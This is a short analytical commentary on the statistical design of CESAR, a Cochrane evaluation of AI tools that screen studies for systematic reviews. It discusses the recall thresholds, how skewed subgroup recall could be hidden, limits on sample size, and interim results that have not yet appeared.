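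The researchers will stop using a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. They took these limits from a survey of 92 people, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), so the limits reflect what respondents expected, not how much error a review can tolerate. The second limit is also easier to pass with less data, because the confidence interval is wider. A tool that finds 45 of 50 eligible studies can continue, but one that finds 450 of 500 can't, although both have 90% recall.

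A tool with badly skewed recall could pass both tests. If a tenth of the eligible studies were not in English, and the tool found 60% of those and 99% of the rest, its overall recall would be 95%.

Neither the presentation nor the abstract of the published protocol, by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), lists recall by type of study as an outcome. CESAR is probably too small to measure it well. If each of 15 updates had 20 eligible studies and used one of the two tools, each tool would be tested on about 150 eligible studies. Reliably detecting a difference between 95% recall for one type of study and 85% for another takes about 390 if a fifth of the studies are of the less common type. An update may well have fewer than 20 eligible studies, because it covers only research published since the last search.

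CESAR uses a convenience sample of review updates, and many Cochrane reviews accept only randomised trials, so it may reveal little about how the tools treat other study designs. The comparison also won't detect studies that both the human control and a tool miss.

CESAR could still find a very large gap, or a case where missed studies changed a review's conclusion. Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year, but it doesn't appear to have published any yet. If it releases the tools' decisions on every record, other researchers could label the eligible studies by language, design and result, and combine them with data from other reviews.
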